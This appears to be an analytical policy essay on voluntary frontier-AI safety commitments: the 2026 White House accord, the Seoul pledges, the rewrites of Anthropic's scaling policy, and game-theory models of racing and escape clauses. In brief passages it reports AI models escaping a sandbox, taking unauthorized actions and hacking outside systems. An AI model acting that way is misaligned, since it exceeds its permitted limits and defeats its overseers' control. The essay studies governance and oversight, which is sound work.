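Suppose that in March 2027 a signer is halfway through training a new model when its internal controls show that the model can break into a typical hospital network in 40 percent of attempts. The internal team confirms the result and reports it. The auditor confirms that the test worked as designed, and the board committee tells the company to fix the problem. The company keeps training and decides to add a filter before release, so all four layers have done their jobs without delaying the model.

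The accord's timing is good because monitoring starts during training. The term "deployment" in the accord could also cover use by the company's own staff, although a company could read it more narrowly.

The accord fails on measurement because it sets no trigger to measure. The minimum standards due in January could supply one. For example, a company might write that training stops if a model breaks into more than 20 percent of test networks. But the company could also leave out such a threshold or raise it later. The accord gives nobody else the power to prevent this, so it also does badly on revocation.

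The accord deals with competition from rivals better than any one company's policy does. It covers the best-known American frontier developers at once, so none of the six signatories is alone in having to hire auditors. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The last test is whether anyone uses the time gained, but the accord is not meant to gain any. Its supporters would call this a strength, because they think the audits improve safety without giving up any of the American lead. For people who think safety research needs an extra year or two, the accord does not address the main problem.

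### Objections and replies

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The January standards only partly address this objection because they are internal. The companies' planned meetings could produce a shared standard, but they would still be setting it for themselves.

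A second gap is that nobody checks the auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls this a "giant loophole" in *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors, but her point is sound. A company that can choose its auditor can avoid the strictest one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient if they want to keep their clients.

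Internal teams can also fail because executives ignore them. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord offers a partial remedy, because executives will find it harder to suppress a warning if the safety team and the auditor both report to a board committee. This remedy depends on directors who are willing to overrule executives when a delay could be very expensive.

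Other critics accept voluntary rules as a first step. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the June order important progress but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office (Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026)). The White House had obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023.

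The administration generally replies that regulation would stifle a technology Trump expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. It gave companies relative freedom at first, but *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives it issued in June as more cautious. According to Open Magazine, the administration has also considered making the accord legally binding. It would then have to settle questions the text now leaves open, such as who decides whether a company has broken its promise and what happens if it has.

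### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a separate argument against restricting development in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their main claim was that AI will probably change the world the way electricity and the internet did. The effects may be enormous, but they should take decades, because organizations adopt new tools much more slowly than researchers invent them. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis, for example, has to test it, retrain its doctors and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor did not defend self-policing, and they supported some regulation, including rules that would give the public more information.

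If this is right, people have time to adapt, and the best protection is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Narayanan and Kapoor thought many defenses belonged outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a salesperson or a criminal, but an email provider can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank, and can block it whichever model wrote it.

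They also argued that limiting who can build powerful AI could make society more fragile. As AI becomes cheaper to build, the limits become harder to enforce. Society also comes to depend on a few companies, and a single leak can defeat a defense that relies on keeping the technology scarce. A country that had used that time to secure its hospitals and power grid would be better prepared.

Supporters of self-regulation gave self-driving cars as an example of market discipline. Uber and Cruise both left the business after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. This supports the claim that unsafe companies lose out, but California regulators had also suspended Cruise's permits, so market pressure was not the only cause. A car crash is also easier to see and to blame on a company than harm from a model used inside a laboratory.

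Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do almost everything people can do, and that AI this capable would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that it would be bad if an AI rapidly improved itself in secret inside a company, and that governments should watch for this.

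The argument for resilience is weakest for AI self-improvement. Hospitals and banks are cautious about adopting new technology, and this slow adoption protects society, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready. If automated research produced five years of advances in one year, hospitals would have only that year to do five years of security work.

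## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

It is too soon to tell whether the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 will keep to it. But AI companies also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence of what 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53 percent on average.

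### How the 2023 promises fared

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help the public identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

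The White House did not specify what would count as keeping these promises. Wang and colleagues therefore turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments. One question was whether a company limited access to model weights to staff whose jobs required it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only material the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the others by discussion.

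OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 percent and Microsoft 73 percent. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their models' abilities, so they would probably have done that without promising anything.

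The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent in their summary, which gives Palantir no marks, and 23 percent in their detailed results, which give it full marks. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The commitment made little sense for some signatories because they developed few models of their own.

This gap is worrying because METR had argued that a developer needs strong security before it can safely even build a dangerous model. Only three of the 30 questions concern model weights, so a company that did everything else it had promised but left its weights unprotected would score 90 percent. A high total is therefore a poor guide to whether a company is ready to train a more dangerous model.

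### What public evidence can miss

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. The signatories had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company might also have good reason to keep quiet about its security, because a detailed description could help a thief.

Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting child sexual abuse material. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping the public identify AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produced any. The eight companies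 that did averaged 84 percent.

Companies grade themselves even more generously. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding people who reported flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it had not specified that its reward program covered AI systems.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of what those companies promised the White House was what they were already doing.

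None of the 30 questions is about whether a company held back a model or slowed its training, because the White House had not asked companies to do either. A company could therefore have scored 100 percent while developing AI as fast as possible.

### The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise much closer to a pause. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

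Nine of the signatories had also made the White House commitments, according to Wang and colleagues' lists. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. This made the Seoul promise unusually broad, since few rules of conduct for frontier developers cover both American and Chinese companies.

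But each company chooses its own risk thresholds. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and neither can reduce the risk. If one company's threshold were 1 in 10,000, it would have to abandon its model. If the other's were 1 in 100, it could release its model, and both companies would have kept their promises.

The signatories also promised to publish their thresholds and procedures by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon and Meta published frameworks shortly before the summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. In early 2026, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, in a post for the research institute GovAI (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Even if all twelve had signed in Seoul, four signatories would still have lacked a comparable framework about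 a year after the deadline.

The frameworks that companies did publish were often weaker than the promise. Few included a firm promise to halt development, although the Seoul clause requires such a halt. Under Amazon's framework, for example, the company would hold back only public deployment.

Most signatories therefore kept their promise to publish a document. Their promise to abandon a model if its risks are intolerable is much harder to check, because a company doesn't have to act on it unless the company itself declares a risk intolerable.

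### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than most companies and left an unusually complete record. It has published nine versions of its responsible scaling policy (RSP) in less than three years, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ends with a log of the changes.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to stop training if a test raised an alarm before the matching security was ready. Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023 as "a public commitment to a concrete framework", and warned in the same sentence that the framework would evolve. It was more emphatic in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. There, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the RSP unilaterally and described "our commitment to pause the scaling" as perhaps the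 policy's most notable aspect.

From the start, the promise had an exception for a situation few companies would ever face. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

In version 2.0, Anthropic made the exception much wider. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This is far more likely than an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would then invest in persuading the US government to act.

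Anthropic put the clause in a footnote. The opening page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2025 version repeats the sentence.

| Version | Date | Main changes to what Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
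| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider escape clause; time limit between tests raised from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No further promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Pause promise removed; Roadmap and Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Freedom to pause stated explicitly |
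| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power over outside reviews for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; public notice of redactions |

Several of the smaller changes relaxed a commitment after a company had failed to meet it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the time limit to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made its teams rush. That is a sensible reason, and few companies would have volunteered the information.

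Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

Also in May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

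Each explanation is plausible, but Anthropic made two of these changes within weeks of when the stricter wording would have applied, and outsiders could not tell how much convenience had influenced the reasoning.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

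Anthropic had planned to protect future models from theft by states, a standard that the research organization RAND calls Security Level 4. It now lists that standard as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, the company would write a full argument that it had controlled the risks. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was not at that level, but noted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly hard.

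The company kept the safeguards already in force, including its ASL-3 protections. It also kept an executive responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures.

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap publicly lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and promises to grade itself on them, though they are "not hard commitments." The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are a firmer commitment. In each one, Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk from its public models and some internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

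If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic must also commission an outside review, but only when a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

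For these highly capable models, Anthropic recommends that each developer in the industry make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive, can misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and improve its red-teaming. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

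### The promise to delay that remains

Anthropic removed some of its promises to delay, but in an appendix it still promises to hold back highly capable models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors.

| Competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
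| Some have one or soon will, and all of those can make a strong safety argument | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one of those cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |

Suppose three rivals are a few months behind Anthropic, and only two of them can show that their models are safe. Anthropic may then continue without a strong safety argument of its own, because one rival that can't show this is enough to release it from the promise. The company considers this situation likely enough to prepare for. In the current version, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

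Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, who keep much of their work secret. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. If it is unsure how close a competitor is, it can conclude that neither promise applies.

The change from version 2.2 is smaller than it looks, because the old escape clause could have led to the same result. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and reserve the right to lower it, and now starts from a lower level and promises to raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old wording, however, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception and explain itself to the government, while now it can go ahead without an exception.

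### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that a company stopping alone may fall behind less careful ones. The other reasons he and Anthropic gave would matter even to a company with no close competitors.

One reason for changing Anthropic's old policy was that it discouraged honesty. A company that declares its model has crossed a threshold may have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work, so its staff have a reason to find that the model falls just short. This problem affects any if-then commitment in which the company does its own testing. Anthropic could have reduced it by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Instead it removed most of the consequences. Staff now have less reason to hide a bad result, but the company also has to do less in response to one.

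Another reason was that some of the safeguards might be impossible. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that RAND's own highest standard, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

The politics had also disappointed RSP supporters, who saw company policies as a step toward regulation. Anthropic had hoped that once models reached dangerous thresholds, governments would see the evidence and require the same safeguards of every developer. By February 2026, the company had concluded that safety had yet to win much support in Washington, and Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

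These are good reasons to think the old promise was hard to keep, but they do less to justify having made it so confidently. RAND's assessment concerned technology, but in 2023 people could already foresee competition and slow legislation. METR proposed an escape clause that year because of careless rivals.

### Whether staff had promised more

Some people felt that Anthropic had misled them. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's essay on the new version, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him there so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Another reader wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

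A defender of the rewrite replied that few of the people making these complaints had said who promised what. Karnofsky himself accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Nobody can check what employees said in private, but the company's published statements support much of the complaint. Anthropic called the policy unilateral and drew attention to its "commitment to pause" while leaving the escape clause in a footnote. But it also said from the beginning that the policy would change. A careful reader in 2023 would have expected new tests and safeguards, but probably not the removal of the feature Anthropic considered most notable.

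A promise that a company can revoke may still influence what it does, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. By Anthropic's own account, its old policy pushed it to build better safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. So one critic overstated the problem in arguing that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The objection does apply to a pause, though, because stopping could cost a company so much money that it might choose the embarrassment instead.

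### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and then became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more information. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

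They also thought something had been lost. A pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They did not expect a Risk Report to have the same effect, even if Anthropic admitted in it that the risk was unacceptably high. They minded the loss less than some others did, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

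Their list of choices leaves out at least one, which was for Anthropic to keep the promise and make it harder to abandon, for example by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to agree to any weakening. Williams and Freund did suggest smaller promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

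They also worried about other companies, many of which had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A rival could cite the new version as a reason to weaken its own promises without adopting the Roadmap or the Risk Reports, the transparency measures meant to make up for Anthropic's retreat. Anthropic's example, which was supposed to encourage a race to the top, would then have lowered standards elsewhere.

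### The record since the rewrite

Anthropic has kept many of the promises it made in 2026. By April, it had met two Roadmap goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. In August, it published its *Risk Report* (2026). In October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a harder goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outside participants in its reward programs. Amodei says the outside evaluators that Anthropic promised in September to admit have begun work.

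This is a good record, although Anthropic chose the goals and judged most of the results. Anthropic can also meet these goals while it trains the next model, unlike the old promise. Launching a research project is easier than making it succeed, and the company has since replaced that first goal with more detailed ones.

The new policy soon faced a harder case. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10, Anthropic told US financial regulators it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

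This is the threshold that defines a highly capable model, so the remaining promises to delay may now matter. They cover models that Anthropic has built and, if it is in the lead, models it is about to build. Whether they require any delay depends on how soon Anthropic expects to build such a model and what it believes about its competitors.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause nine months earlier. By contrast, its review of the first two and a half years of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) described safeguards it had built but no halt in training.

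A company can therefore hold back without promising to, if its leaders want to. But outsiders can't rely on this kind of voluntary pause, because the same leaders can end it at any time. A pause in general release also leaves the company free to keep using its new models internally.

### Cost, visibility and the power to rewrite

Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. Every White House signatory described its models' capabilities, and most of the largest developers published a safety framework. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards and called the burden on its operations reasonable. But it gave up the promises that could have delayed its training by months or required security it might not be able to build alone.

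A company is also more likely to keep a promise if outsiders can check whether it has. Anyone can check whether a report has appeared by its due date, and xAI's delay was obvious to everyone who looked for its framework. But outsiders cannot see how well a company protects its model weights, and the White House signatories had the least evidence to show on that promise. Anthropic's late tests became public only because the company disclosed them.

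Anthropic's promise to pause was among the best-known in the industry, but the company still removed it, doing so openly and giving its reasons. Anthropic never had to break the promise because it could change the text first. In February 2026, it wrote that it was restructuring the policy before the company reached the higher safety levels, where the most demanding requirements would have applied.

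Withdrawing promises before they fall due makes a company's record of compliance look better than it is. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps the eight easy ones, and withdraws the two hard ones a month before they fall due. It has broken none of its promises, and an auditor who checks its conduct against its current policy will find nothing wrong. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures has this limitation, because the reviewers check whether the company followed its policy, not whether the policy became weaker.

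Companies could not rewrite the White House or Seoul commitments in this way, but they did not need to, because the White House commitments were vague enough for companies to declare that they had kept them, and in Seoul each company agreed to a limit that it would set itself. To bind a company, a promise would need a specific requirement, a limit that someone else sets or checks, and a text that the company cannot change alone.

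Under the current version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. A company that wanted outsiders to rely on its promises could instead give a year's notice before weakening any of them, leaving time for employees to object and legislators to respond.

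## Can one company or one country slow down alone?

A company that made its promises impossible to weaken would still have rivals that had promised nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause. It took the same view of a wider halt in a report that Fudan University summarizes, arguing that a laboratory that stopped while the others continued would fall behind without achieving its broader safety aims. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this argument is right.

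### How two careful companies can end up racing

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 points. If both slow down, they split the market and the risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent. If only one races, it takes 90 points of the market and the risk rises to 30 percent. If both race, they split the market again, but the risk rises to 50 percent. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so each developer's expected gain is its market share multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens.

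| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 7, B gets 63 |
| **A races** | A gets 63, B gets 7 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

Whatever B does, A gains 18 points by racing. It gets 63 instead of 45 if B slows down, and 25 instead of 7 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 25 each, although each would have gotten 45 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

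A penalty of more than 18 points for racing would solve the problem. With a fine of 20, a company that raced would get 43 if its rival slowed down and 5 if its rival raced, which is worse than the 45 or 7 it would get by slowing down. If both companies believe the fine will be enforced, neither will race and neither will have to pay it. But if the fine applies only to A, then A slows down, B races, and A gets 7. A national law has this weakness when some of the rivals are abroad.

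A promise that depends on what the rival does can also work. A could announce that it will go slowly as long as B does, and will race as soon as it catches B racing. If A is sure to notice in time, B gets 45 by going slowly and 25 by racing, so it slows down. If A might not notice, B may race in the hope of getting 63. With these numbers, the promise deters B only if A has at least a 47 percent chance of catching it in time.

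Lifland and colleagues hope for something similar among AI companies. They suggest that if every company trusted the same outside risk assessments, rivals could reduce their risks step by step in response to one another. But they call this arrangement very fragile, because one company could send everyone back to racing.

The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the risk is 60 percent if one company races and 80 percent if both do. Racing against a slow rival now brings A only 36 points, so A would rather slow down if B does. But if B races, A still does better by racing too (10 points instead of 4). Neither company wants a race, but either might start one out of fear of the other. A fine is no longer necessary, and it may be enough for each company to convince the other that it will go slowly. Leaders who think racing is extremely dangerous should therefore reach a deal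 more easily than leaders who think it is moderately dangerous.

### What makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Being careful slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

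The model includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of caution can equal its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful than that, the second team would want to take more risk to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20 percent. If the enmity falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50 percent, and at 0.2 the leader can take every precaution.

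Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely. One reason is that a crowded race tends to be closer. If skill is spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams, but a sixth with five.

They also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much care to give up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that laboratories use a shared measure of capability, for which the company has published its own scores. In the model, publishing scores would make the race more dangerous. But teams in the model cannot make agreements or check each other's precautions, while OpenAI wants the measure as a basis for shared limits.

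The Anh Han and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled a population of developers who can make agreements and who copy whichever strategies are doing well. Careless developers move faster but may lose their gains in an accident. Han and colleagues found that punishing everyone who took risks could leave society worse off, because in some conditions the benefits of speed outweighed the danger.

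Their alternative was to let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and to punish only signers who broke it. Either other developers or an institution could punish them. This arrangement led to good results for society in all the short races they considered.

That is encouraging for voluntary rules, but it depends largely on the sanctions. The White House accord has none, and a company that breaks its own safety policy usually risks only its reputation. In the model, accidents also harm mainly the careless developer. An AI takeover would harm everyone, including developers who had kept their word, so fear of an accident would restrain a careless company less than it should.

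### Escape clauses

Without an outside penalty, companies have protected themselves with escape clauses. Anthropic had one from the start, and OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Google DeepMind did something similar in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where it wrote that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

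| Policy | What can release the company | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make its case publicly |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Invest in making the case for US regulation |
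| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers have not adopted similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer has built or released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | No exception needed, because the strictest measures are only recommendations for the industry | Keep its existing safeguards |

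OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's 2024 version because OpenAI would have to point to something a rival had already done, while Anthropic could act on what it expected a rival to do. Under a clause like Anthropic's, two companies could each relax their safeguards because each wrongly suspected the other was about to. For Google DeepMind, it was enough that others had failed to adopt the same protections, even if no rival had been reckless.

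These clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose an expert would need 100, 80 and 60 hours to break the safeguards of companies A, B and C. Each company may relax its safeguards as long as they stay more protective than those of the competitor it is responding to. Company D, which has no policy, releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that an expert can break in 10 hours. C responds by cutting its safeguards to 12 hours to save money and please customers. B then responds to C by cutting to 14 hours, and A responds to B by cutting to 16. All three companies have lost most of their protection without breaking their policies.

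OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this process, but several small increases can add up. If D's model creates a 5 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, A, B and C might each add half a percentage point and call the increase minor. Together they would raise the risk to 6.5 percent, almost a third higher.

A company could limit the damage by making its clause expire after 90 days, when it would have to restore its safeguards or show that the rival still lacked them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has also added an opposite clause, which promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. If several companies made this promise, one company's improvement could spread to the others. But a measure that delays a company by months might not count as comparable in cost, especially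 if the competitor was far behind and had less to lose.

Williams and Freund also point out that if competition stops Anthropic from making stronger promises, the company should push harder for regulation. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than its own argument required.

### Anthropic's delay

Companies have sometimes slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. According to Constantin's article, OpenAI later said that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

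Anthropic also paused some training around that time after Claude took unauthorized actions, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work. This was a small version of a halt that lasts until stated conditions are met.

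Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

Those slowdowns followed accidents. On November 30, Amodei announced one that he said was not a response to any incident. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists several other measures:

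- Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months.
- It will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days.
- It limited the internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.
- It may extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory.

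Anthropic can afford the delay. It had raised $81 billion on November 19 in the largest stock market debut on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares also rose on the news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have decided that six weeks was too short to matter. Still, the rise is some evidence that a public company can announce at least a short delay.

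In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader questioned whether the delay was real, asking if Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the time on later training stages anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Outsiders can't easily tell what schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed, so the true delay could be shorter than six weeks.

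### Why six weeks may gain only a few days

Amodei called the 42-day delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimated, using the AI Futures Project's model, that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate, but it would still mean that Anthropic could make up more than 90 percent of the lost time.

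The main reason is that research continues. Anthropic did not pause its smaller-scale research and development, and Amodei expects this work to recover some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their training methods. MIRI's treaty drafters estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, six weeks of progress would cut it by about 12 percent. A training run that would have taken 100 days would then take 88, and the model would be finished 30 days late instead of 42.

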